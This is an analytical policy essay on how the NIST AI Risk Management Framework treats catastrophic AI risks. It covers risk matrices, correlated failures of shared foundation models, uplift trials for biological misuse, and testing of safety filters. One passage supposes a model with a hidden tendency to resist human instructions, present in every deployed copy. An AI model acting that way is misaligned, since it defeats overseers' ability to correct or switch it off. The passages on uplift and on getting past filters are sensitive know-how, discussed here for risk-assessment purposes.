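These faults are common to risk matrices. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined their mathematical properties and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. The comparison of the disaster with the fault is an example of the second error.

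Cox found that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when the frequency and severity of hazards are negatively correlated, meaning that the worse ones tend to be rarer. Decisions based on the matrix may then be worse than random ones. This pattern is common, partly because people work hardest to prevent the most severe accidents and so make them rarer. AI risks probably fit it too, since minor chatbot errors happen constantly while no AI system has caused a global catastrophe.

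An organisation that uses a matrix may still make good decisions. NIST presents its scales as examples that organisations can change, and warns that having few levels makes risks hard to compare. An organisation could add levels at both ends, or review every possible catastrophe separately. NIST does not require a matrix for AI, although the red-amber-green scale suggested in the Playbook could cause similar problems.

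Using the grid, an organisation could add "global catastrophe" to its list of risks, rate it "Low" in good faith, and give it no further attention. Any guidance on catastrophic risks would therefore need to name them and explain how to rate them.

### Precedent and due care

Another argument for including these harms is that NIST has done so before. The impact scale in its risk-assessment guide, SP 800-30, already covers catastrophic effects, a precedent cited in 2022 by Barrett and colleagues and by Schuett and Anderljung. The guide's examples of harm to the nation include the loss of an entire critical infrastructure sector and the government's inability to continue operating. Schuett and Anderljung therefore had good grounds to treat catastrophic risk as a normal subject for NIST.

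However, the precedent is limited. NIST designed the guide for threats that act through an information system, such as break-ins, data corruption or loss of service. A model that works as intended and gives a paying customer useful advice on making a weapon does not fit easily into any of these categories. The scale also goes no higher than harm to one country, so Barrett and colleagues adapted it to include "society as a whole". The guide also contains the grid that can rate a catastrophe as a low risk. The precedent supports using the word "catastrophic", but NIST would need a better method for assessing the harms that word describes.

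The other argument is about due care, the caution that the law expects of a reasonable person or company. Barrett and colleagues suggest that courts and insurers may expect AI companies to show reasonable use of the AI RMF in high-stakes settings. They compare it with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, whose profiles NIST has described as "strong artifacts for demonstrating due care". So a voluntary framework can influence what companies have to do. Legislators also sometimes turn voluntary standards into legal requirements.

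If this is right, a company could follow every part of a framework that leaves out catastrophic risks, never look for them, and later present its records as evidence that it was careful. Clear guidance on these risks would make that defence harder.

The evidence for the argument is limited. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) also predicts that courts and insurers may look to the AI RMF, but in nearly the same words as Barrett and colleagues, so it is hardly independent support. Both describe only what courts "may" do. Fear of lawsuits might also lead a company to avoid writing down a catastrophic risk, since the record could show that the company knew about it.

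Requiring due care could also close only part of the gap between the company and society. US courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The company that refused the $5 million safeguard would fail this test, because the safeguard would have reduced expected losses by $50 million. A court could therefore make the company pay for harm to outsiders, but it could collect only $10 billion of the $1 trillion. An insurer might do more by requiring the safeguard before selling a policy, but it would not bear the full loss either, because policies have limits too.

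### Can tiny probabilities justify anything?

Multiplying a harm's probability by its severity gives a result even when the probability is made up. If the possible loss is large enough, a tiny invented probability can make the risk look enormous and seem to justify almost any expense.

Posner's work shows how much estimates of expected loss depend on the assumed probability. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which a critic at the Mises Institute ridiculed as an attempt to price something that has no price. At that figure, a technology with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction each year has an expected annual loss of $600 million, but the loss falls to $600,000 if the chance is one in a billion. When nobody has data to choose between these probabilities, an activist can use the higher one and a company the lower one.

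Physicists faced this problem around 2000, when a new particle collider was about to start at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Some people feared that it might create an exotic form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. Most experts thought this almost impossible. Two teams tried to put an upper limit on the probability, partly by using the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays as evidence. The limits Parson reports range from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion a year, depending on the team and its assumptions.

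With a world population of about six billion at the time, the highest limit allows up to 120,000 expected deaths a year, and the lowest allows about one every 80 years. A regulator who relied on the formula alone could have defended either banning the collider or ignoring the risk. The collider has since run without creating such matter, and later theoretical work strengthened the case that the disaster is impossible.

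Posner (2006) replies in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* that rough estimates are still useful, and that comparing costs with benefits also rules out excessive precautions. In his example, a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. Warning systems and public education would be worth their moderate cost. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost more than the expected yearly losses it prevented.

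This answer works well when the probability is roughly known, as it is for tsunamis, but it is weaker for events that have never happened. The Center for Effective Government, in its review of *Catastrophe*, notes that Posner himself recognises that unknowable probabilities make ordinary cost-benefit analysis difficult. Posner persuaded Parson that each of the four risks in the book deserves more effort, but Parson thought that the support came from arguments specific to each risk and that the general method did not hold up well. For AI, this suggests that a framework should rely more on evidence about particular dangers, such as tests of whether a model helps people make weapons, than on a single estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

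It can be a mistake to dismiss a risk because it seems distant. In 2004, Posner set aside super-intelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance. Two decades later, governments are testing advanced AI models for catastrophic dangers.

In *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argues that the probability of a disastrous collapse in human welfare from climate change is large enough to matter, even though nobody can know it objectively. An analyst who leaves out such a risk because its probability is uncertain in effect sets the probability to zero, which is probably a worse guess than a rough estimate.

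Weitzman supported this view with a mathematical result he called the dismal theorem. Because data are limited, analysts cannot be sure how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Allowing for this uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than a normal bell curve would suggest, a pattern known as a fat tail. Worse outcomes are still less likely than milder ones, but under Weitzman's assumptions the loss of welfare grows faster than the probability shrinks. The expected loss then has no upper limit unless the analyst imposes one, and the estimate depends heavily on the limit chosen.

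William Nordhaus, another economist, objected that the theorem leads to implausible conclusions. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he calculated that, under the theorem, the world should spend $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. Actual spending on finding and tracking dangerous asteroids was perhaps $4 million a year.

Nordhaus's example is a strong objection to treating losses as unlimited, but a much weaker one to Baum's formula. With Posner's figure of $600 trillion for extinction, a one-in-100-billion chance gives an expected loss of only $6,000. If the loss is finite, a low enough probability makes the risk small. The formula goes wrong when someone treats the loss as practically infinite or gives a far-fetched event a probability that is much too high.

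Weitzman's argument therefore works best as a reason not to ignore a poorly understood risk, but it cannot settle how much to spend. He tentatively found "some support" in economics for doing more than slowing the build-up of carbon dioxide. He could also draw on many scientific estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, whereas nobody has comparable estimates of how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe.

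The precautionary principle, an idea from environmental law, offers a reason to include these harms without multiplying probability by severity. It supports protection against harms that science cannot yet establish. In its broadest form it is little help, because precautions can also cause harm. Delaying a medical AI system, for example, might lead to deaths. Some legal scholars therefore prefer a narrower version that applies only to catastrophic harms and still takes account of the precaution's downsides. This version gives a developer a reason to investigate a credible route to catastrophe before anyone can quantify the risk, though someone must still decide which routes are credible.

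Expected losses also don't determine how to divide money among many dangers. The American Economic Association notes in a research summary that governments should consider all potential catastrophes together, whereas cost-benefit studies usually consider them one at a time. If each of eleven threats seemed to justify spending a tenth of national income, addressing all of them would cost more than the entire national income. An AI company cannot weigh its model's risks against those of asteroids and pandemics on society's behalf, so the expected loss it records is at best one input to a wider government decision.

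How much the objection matters for the AI RMF depends on what NIST asks organisations to do. If a developer only has to consider whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe and record the answer, a far-fetched scenario takes a few hours of work. If it has to stop development, a mistake could cost billions of dollars and delay useful products. NIST's existing sentence on catastrophic risks calls for stopping development and gives no minimum likelihood, so on a literal reading a tiny invented probability would be enough to halt a project. Guidance that told developers to look for catastrophic risks early and match their response to the strength of the evidence would be less open to this objection than the current text.

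## Why do failures that strike many systems at once need their own treatment?

An organisation can assess its own AI system carefully and still miss the risk of a correlated failure, in which products from many organisations fail together because they are built on the same general-purpose model. The model may have been flawed from the start, or a faulty update can reach all the products overnight. An attacker who finds a weakness in the model may also be able to use it against all of them.

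Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University described this problem in a 2021 report that introduced the term "foundation model" for such general-purpose models. They wrote of the models' "one-to-many nature", meaning that a few models underlie many applications and pass on their properties to them. Cost pushes the market in this direction. In a later paper, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and others point out that these models need such large resources that developers must spread the cost over many uses.

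In April 2022, Schuett and Anderljung asked NIST to add "systemic risks from foundation models" to the AI RMF's chart of harms. For example, a model with poor cybersecurity could make many applications insecure. They also worried that organisations would take the draft's category "harm to a system" to mean damage to an AI system, and overlook diffuse harm caused by many AI systems. NIST's final chart prevents that misreading by using "harm to an ecosystem" instead, but it does not mention foundation models. Schuett and Anderljung said they did not know how large these risks were, or what part risk management should play in reducing them.

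### The arithmetic of a shared failure

Reliability engineers, who study how equipment breaks down, met the same problem in nuclear power stations. A station has spare pumps in case one fails, but all the pumps can stop together if they contain the same badly made part. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model, a simple method from the 1970s, divides each component's chance of failure into a part that affects it alone and a part that affects every component at once. Beta (β) is the shared fraction:

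β = probability of shared failure ÷ total probability of failure

Suppose 1,000 operators of hospitals, power grids and waterworks each use an AI system with a 1% chance of serious failure every year. If the failures are independent, β, the share of each system's risk that comes from a shared cause, is zero. If all the systems use the same model and a tenth of each system's risk comes from it, β is 0.1. Each system then has roughly a 0.9% chance of failing independently and a 0.1% chance of failing together with all the others.

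| | Independent failures (β = 0) | A tenth of the risk is shared (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One operator's chance of failure per year | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Failures in a typical year | About 10 | About 9 |
| Chance that two particular operators fail in the same year | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |

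In both cases, each operator's risk register (its list of risks) would show the same 1% chance of failure and the same loss to that operator. Past records would not help much either, because the shared failure has only about a 1% chance of happening in any given decade. In a decade without it, the operators would have about 90 failures instead of 100, so the more dangerous arrangement would look slightly safer.

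A shared failure does more harm than independent failures, even when the average number of failures is the same. When ten operators fail independently in a year, other hospitals can take the patients and repair crews can travel to where they are needed. Suppose the country could cope with 50 failures at once. Independent failures would practically never exceed that number, while a shared failure of all 1,000 operators would exceed it by 950. Each failure would also do more harm than it would alone, because nobody nearby could help. Adding up the losses in 1,000 separate risk registers would therefore underestimate the total.

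Sharing a model also weakens backups. A hospital might buy a second AI tool to take over if its first one fails, and expect both to fail in the same year only once in 10,000 years. If both tools use the same model and β is 0.1, the hospital should expect both to fail about eleven times as often.

The beta-factor model simplifies by assuming that a shared failure strikes every system. Real products have different safeguards and settings, so some would probably keep working. Engineers can estimate β for pumps from long records of breakdowns, but nobody has comparable records for AI, so the 0.1 used here is only an illustration. Attacks could make the true figure higher, because criminals have good reason to look for a weakness that many targets share.

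Sharing a model can also be worthwhile. If the shared model were reliable enough to cut each operator's chance of failing alone to 0.4% a year, average failures would fall from ten a year to five, even though all 1,000 operators would still fail together once in 1,000 years. That trade might be worthwhile for shops' chatbots but not for water supplies. An operator that considers only its own risk would accept it in both cases. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, Kleinberg and Raghavan similarly concluded in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less precise, independent judgements would.

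### How often different models make the same mistakes

Several studies have found that language models' errors are far from independent, so choosing different models protects operators less than it would if the models failed independently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Pairs of models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random errors would match a third of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% for random errors.

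Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The cause of the agreement makes little difference to an operator, because the backup would still fail when the main system did.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that bought the best model from each of two companies might therefore get less protection from errors than it expected. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

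Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. One rejection is a minor harm, but rejection by every firm can keep a person out of work. Some theoretical work suggests, however, that applicants can benefit on average from shared models because those who get offers have more employers to choose from.

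Other studies have found similar patterns in different tasks:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.
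- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Asking several models and taking the most common answer is therefore a weak safeguard, and so is using one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes.

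None of these results gives a value of β for a power grid. The studies used exam questions, forecasts and job applications, and a wrong answer in a test is not a system failure. Sharing a model also does not guarantee that systems will make the same errors. *Picking on the Same Person* found that systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people, but its results for shared foundation models were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted the model.

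### Outages and shared suppliers

A failure outside AI shows how quickly a shared component can disrupt many organisations. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, because many large organisations that provide essential services used the same product. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

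On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI reported a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre that also affected other companies using the site. Nobody has publicly confirmed a common cause. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three services to fail at once. Even if the timing was a coincidence, a company that planned to switch from one of these services to another could have found both unavailable that morning.

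Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen distinguish concentration risk from correlation risk in a November 2026 report, which Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) summarises. Concentration risk comes from depending on the same supplier, as CrowdStrike's customers did. Correlation risk comes from different systems making similar bad decisions, as in the tests of language models. Correlation can be harder to notice, because the systems keep running and their answers agree. The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives. It did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, so it is better evidence of where problems could arise than of how large they are.

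Financial regulators have some of the best figures on concentration. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority asked firms about AI for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that mattered most to the firms. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported for cloud services and computing power. The same article reports that only 24% of firms had a deep understanding of the outside systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety.

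The survey relies on self-reports from about 100 firms, and its 79% figure refers to computing, not AI models. The results show that firms depend heavily on a few suppliers, but not how many of their AI systems would fail if a particular model failed.

The same dependence is growing in physical infrastructure. *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), describes AI as becoming essential to running the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks that they still struggle to contain.

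Pendleton and colleagues also point out that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, because AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. After a blackout, a grid operator might need AI to restore power when the data centre running that AI has also shut down. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in. Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to build in resilience now, since changes will be much more expensive once infrastructure depends on AI. They are extrapolating from present trends, and a sudden failure across all US infrastructure remains hypothetical.

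### What a framework could ask for

The AI RMF already advises an organisation to plan for the failure of a high-risk system from an outside supplier. But if 1,000 operators all plan to switch to the same backup supplier, their plans could fail together, either because both suppliers use the same cloud service or because the backup cannot handle so many new customers at once. A framework could include four further requests, shown here for the hospital that uses AI to rank emergency patients.

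| Request | What the hospital would do | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency disclosure | Ask its supplier which model, cloud service and data sources the tool relies on | The supplier may not know what its own suppliers use, or may refuse to tell |
| Concentration reporting | Send the answers to a body that counts how many hospitals rely on each model | Attackers could use the list to choose a target |
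| Fallback without AI | Have nurses practise ranking patients themselves, and check how long they can keep up | Staff lose skills that they rarely use |
| Sector-wide tests | Join other hospitals in an exercise in which they all lose the same model on the same day | Exercises take staff away from patients |

This kind of exercise tests for an outage but would miss errors that nobody notices. To find those errors, the organisers could give every hospital's tool the same difficult cases and count how many tools made the same mistake, much as Kim and colleagues did with exam questions.

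A fallback is easiest to keep while people still do the work. In England, about half of the public health service's hospital trusts have access to AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays, according to Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* Radiologists can still read the images without the tools. If trusts later employed fewer radiologists because the tools saved time, losing the tools would do more damage. The article is about AI providers running out of money, which is another way for many users to lose the same service at once.

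These requests differ in how much one organisation gains from them alone. The hospital benefits from a fallback whatever other hospitals do. Its disclosure shows that it depends on a particular model, but the danger becomes visible only when somebody combines the answers from many organisations. NIST could do this for a voluntary survey, but it has no power to demand answers. Several other bodies could do part of the work:

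- **Model developers** know who buys access to their models. They may not know which products other companies build with them, or whether a customer uses the model to write advertisements or to control a water pump.
- **Insurers** have money at stake. If one insurer covered all 1,000 operators for $1 million each, it would pay an average of $10 million a year with or without the shared model, but the shared failure would cost it $1 billion at once. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports a warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that such losses could spread across sectors and countries and are hard to model with existing methods. However, an insurer sees only its own customers.
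- **Sector regulators** can demand information. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, which supervisors use to identify the suppliers that matter most. But a financial regulator would not see that hospitals and power grids use the same model as the banks.
- **A central government agency** could combine information across sectors. ARI, a US advocacy group, proposes treating AI infrastructure as a critical sector in its own right, partly because the government does not currently map its assets or coordinate its protection. In HSToday's *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky similarly calls for more information sharing, and argues that the companies that make large language models are only part of the infrastructure that needs attention.

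NIST could make this work easier by setting a common format for disclosure, perhaps in its planned profile for critical infrastructure. If one hospital recorded its tool's brand name and another recorded the exact version of the underlying model, nobody could tell from those records whether the two hospitals depended on the same model.

### When a shared failure would be global

A failure can reach every continent and still fall well short of a global catastrophe. Parametrix, a cloud-outage insurer, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The worldwide cost was higher, but far below Bostrom and Ćirković's upper marker of $10 trillion. Almost all the affected computers were running again within about ten days.

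*Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) defines its subject as the possibility that one failure sends out "widening ripples with catastrophic consequences", and contrasts this with most cyber incidents, which have a narrow set of victims. How far the harm spreads depends on what the systems do, how long they stay down and whether anyone outside the affected area can help. If every waterworks in one region used the same AI control system and it failed during a heatwave, people could die, but the disaster would stay local because neighbouring regions could send water and engineers.

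An outage could become a global catastrophe only if the same model ran power, payments and food transport in many countries, the failure lasted for weeks, and too few people were able to run those services without AI. Current AI use is well short of that. In the UK financial survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy.

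A shared weakness in a model's safeguards could have global effects without any outage. If someone published a way to make a widely used model help with biological weapons, anyone with access to the model could try it until the developer fixed the problem, or indefinitely on a downloaded copy, and a single success might start a pandemic.

Loss of control could also make many systems fail at once. Suppose a highly capable model had a hidden tendency to resist human instructions. Every organisation using the model would have a copy with that tendency, and one event could trigger the tendency in many copies at once. A company might rate its own copy as a moderate risk because its staff could switch that copy off, without knowing whether anyone could switch off all the others.

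## Can an organisation manage a risk it cannot measure?

Nobody has measured how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe. Technology companies have asked NIST not to treat the lack of such measurements as a sign of danger.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for large technology companies, commented on NIST's second draft of the AI RMF in 2022. It asked for the framework to state that being unable to measure a risk "does not imply that an AI system poses high or infinite risk". It added that missing data should not justify halting all use or development of a technology. ITI also asked for advice on reasonable steps to take when nobody can measure a risk, provided that the steps did not limit innovation and investment. The US Chamber of Commerce had asked for much the same advice in 2021.

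A good reason for the request is that no company has complete data about a new product. If missing data counted as evidence of danger, the maker of a film recommendation system would have to prove that the system could not cause a catastrophe, which no test can prove.

An organisation may also be unable to tell whether its precautions against an unmeasured risk are working. Elham Tabassi of NIST said in *AI Risk Management*, a discussion of the framework, that NIST wanted it to be measurable because "if you cannot measure it, you cannot improve it".

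### The sentence NIST adopted

NIST accepted part of ITI's request. *Challenges for AI Risk Management*, a reposted extract from the August 2022 draft, begins by noting that poorly understood risks are difficult to measure and then turns to data from outside suppliers. In version 1.0, NIST inserted a sentence after the first point, stating that the inability to measure AI risks does not imply that a system necessarily poses "either a high or low risk". NIST probably adapted this sentence from ITI's, since the wording is so similar.

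| If nobody can measure a risk, should an organisation... | ITI, 2022 | NIST, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| conclude that the risk is high? | No | Not necessarily |
| conclude that the risk is low? | Not addressed | Not necessarily |
| halt all use or development? | No, missing data does not justify it | Not addressed |

The words "or low" make a practical difference. A developer that had never tested whether its model helps people make weapons could have cited the AI RMF as a reason not to worry if NIST had used ITI's wording. Under NIST's wording, the missing test doesn't support a conclusion that the risk is either high or low.

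However, the sentence does not tell the developer to run the test. NIST's advice to stop work applies when catastrophic risks "are present", and a developer that has not looked for such a risk can say it has no evidence of one. It therefore has less reason to stop than a developer that has tested and found one.

ITI objected only to halting *all* use or development. A developer that lacks data could take less drastic steps, such as running more tests or releasing the model to a few customers first. ITI also warned that the limits of measurement could lead organisations to overlook some harms, which is a reason to look harder for them.

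### Managing a risk without a probability

Baum already thought in 2021 that many developers would be unable to accurately estimate the probability or consequences of new or rare events, because they would have little or no real-world data. But he suggested that they might be better at assessing the factors that make such events more likely or more harmful. For example, a developer cannot calculate the chance that its model will help start a pandemic, but it can find out whether the model gives correct laboratory advice, whether anyone can download it, and whether someone checks who the customers are.

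Doctors do something similar when they use blood pressure to judge a patient's risk of a stroke, which they can do because researchers have followed large numbers of patients and recorded who had strokes. Researchers cannot collect such data on AI catastrophes, and Baum acknowledged that there might be no consensus on how the factors affect the risk. He suggested that NIST do research to help fill this gap. For now, a developer can see that a factor has become worse but cannot tell how much the risk has grown.

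Barrett and colleagues proposed checking an organisation's work instead. They wanted guidance to be "measurable or at least documentable", and counted something as measurable if a programmer's test or an auditor could verify it, even without a number. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company had listed the ways people might misuse its model and that it reviewed the list every year. They also shared some of ITI's concerns, since they ruled out guidance that would impose unreasonable costs or hold back beneficial uses of AI.

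Under this approach, a company can complete every step and still overlook the worst misuse. The auditor would know that the company had made a list, but not whether the model was safe. Still, outsiders could at least tell which companies had looked for catastrophic risks.

An organisation can also keep unmeasured risks on a register so that it does not forget them. Two subcategories of the Core describe related practices, although neither mentions a register. Under Measure 1.1, NIST expects an organisation to document the risks that it will not or cannot measure. Measure 3.2 covers risks that are hard to assess with current techniques, but it is weaker because the organisation only has to *consider* ways of tracking them, and could then decide not to.

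NIST's Playbook suggests naming the people responsible for tracking these risks and offering bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting faults. It also suggests recording how often a hard-to-measure problem occurs, and how severe it is, before deciding whether to go ahead with the next version of a system. This suits frequent problems that are difficult to define, such as tactless replies. But AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so a record of past occurrences is little help in judging the risk from the next model. It would be more useful to record the latest test results and which result would make the company change its plans.

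The entry also has to reach senior leaders. Under NIST's October guidance on technology risks, Witte's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2026), they see a risk profile of the whole organisation that draws on such registers. If a company ranked these risks by expected cost, an entry without a number could be left out before the leaders saw it.

### Capabilities, safeguards and disasters

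All these approaches work better if a developer can measure something relevant to the risk, even if not the risk itself. The table separates three kinds of measurement, using the example of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

| What people measure | The question | How they can answer it | What they still do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability | How much could the model help if it did not refuse? | Test questions, or trials in which people attempt a task | Whether anyone will try, and whether safeguards will stop them |
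| A safeguard | How often does the model or its filters block dangerous requests? | Testers try to get past them | Whether someone will find a method that the testers missed |
| The probability of a disaster | How likely is a pandemic that AI helped to cause? | Expert judgement | Whether the experts are right |

The cheapest way to measure a capability is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that testers can give to any model. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, its first benchmark made with NIST's AI centre, now abbreviated CAISSI. DualChem should help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

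NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge". In a list of open questions about measuring AI, NIST also says that some published results leave out error bars and that many evaluations have no relevant baseline, such as human performance. Without a baseline, a high score on a chemistry benchmark does not show whether the model helps people more than a textbook would.

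These tests also reveal more about misuse than about loss of control. Researchers can directly test what a person can do with the model's help, which determines the danger of misuse, but the danger of loss of control depends on how the model itself behaves, and it might behave differently in a test.

### A laboratory trial of uplift

Uplift measures an AI model's capability by how much it adds to what a person can do without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

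The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
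| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily have been due to chance. The difference in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance. Other results also suggested that AI helped modestly. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

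The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, a trial with these numbers would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Three more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 9.1%, above the internet group's.

### What the trial does not show about later models

Developers have released several generations of more capable models since the trial. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and the newest model, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the trial ended.

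Some of the obstacles in the trial are also likely to shrink. The models often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and materials, but newer AI tools for biology make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences. Many participants also didn't make full use of the models. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. People may get better at using the models with practice. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

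The trial may also have made the work look easier than it would be for an attacker, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one complete process. The trial tested only novices, so it does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, they also outperformed experts who had only the internet. The models alone often outperformed the novices who used them.

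The two results are compatible because AI can help a great deal with knowledge and planning but much less with work that requires manual skill. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques. If machines take over more manual laboratory work, the computer tests may become a better guide to the danger.

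### NIST's draft on measuring uplift

When the method affects the result this much, a company could choose the kind of study most likely to reassure people, and a critic could choose the kind most likely to alarm them. An agreed method would make this harder. NIST released a first public draft of *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801) on 24 November 2026. The public can comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

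Anyone designing an uplift study has to decide who takes part, what the comparison group may use, and whether the model's safeguards are switched on. The two February studies also raise the question of whether a computer test is enough. Even with a common method, NIST or someone else would have to decide how much uplift is too much. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much novice uplift is meaningful.

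Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory and published about six months after the trial ended. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial. A developer could not repeat such a trial before every release, so it would probably have to rely on faster tests and use occasional laboratory trials to check whether those tests are reliable.

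### How well tests can measure a safeguard

Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so their trial measured the models' capability but not the safeguards. A developer needs to measure both, because the harm a weak filter could allow depends on how much the model can help with weapons.

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous advice from a model, and its filter blocks all of them. The filter might still fail about three times in every 1,000 attempts, because a filter with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of blocking all 1,000. If people made a million attempts after release, about 3,000 could succeed. That might be acceptable for insulting replies, but even one success could be too many for advice on starting a pandemic.

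This calculation assumes that the public would try the same methods as the testers. Someone who discovered a new method might get past the filter every time. Tests can find weaknesses in a safeguard, but passing them does not show that it will keep working, so a developer also has to watch for new methods after release.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Estimates of the probability of a global catastrophe from AI rest mainly on judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting short-term events, and others were experts on particular threats. The table gives the median estimates of superforecasters and AI experts for events before 2100.

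| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

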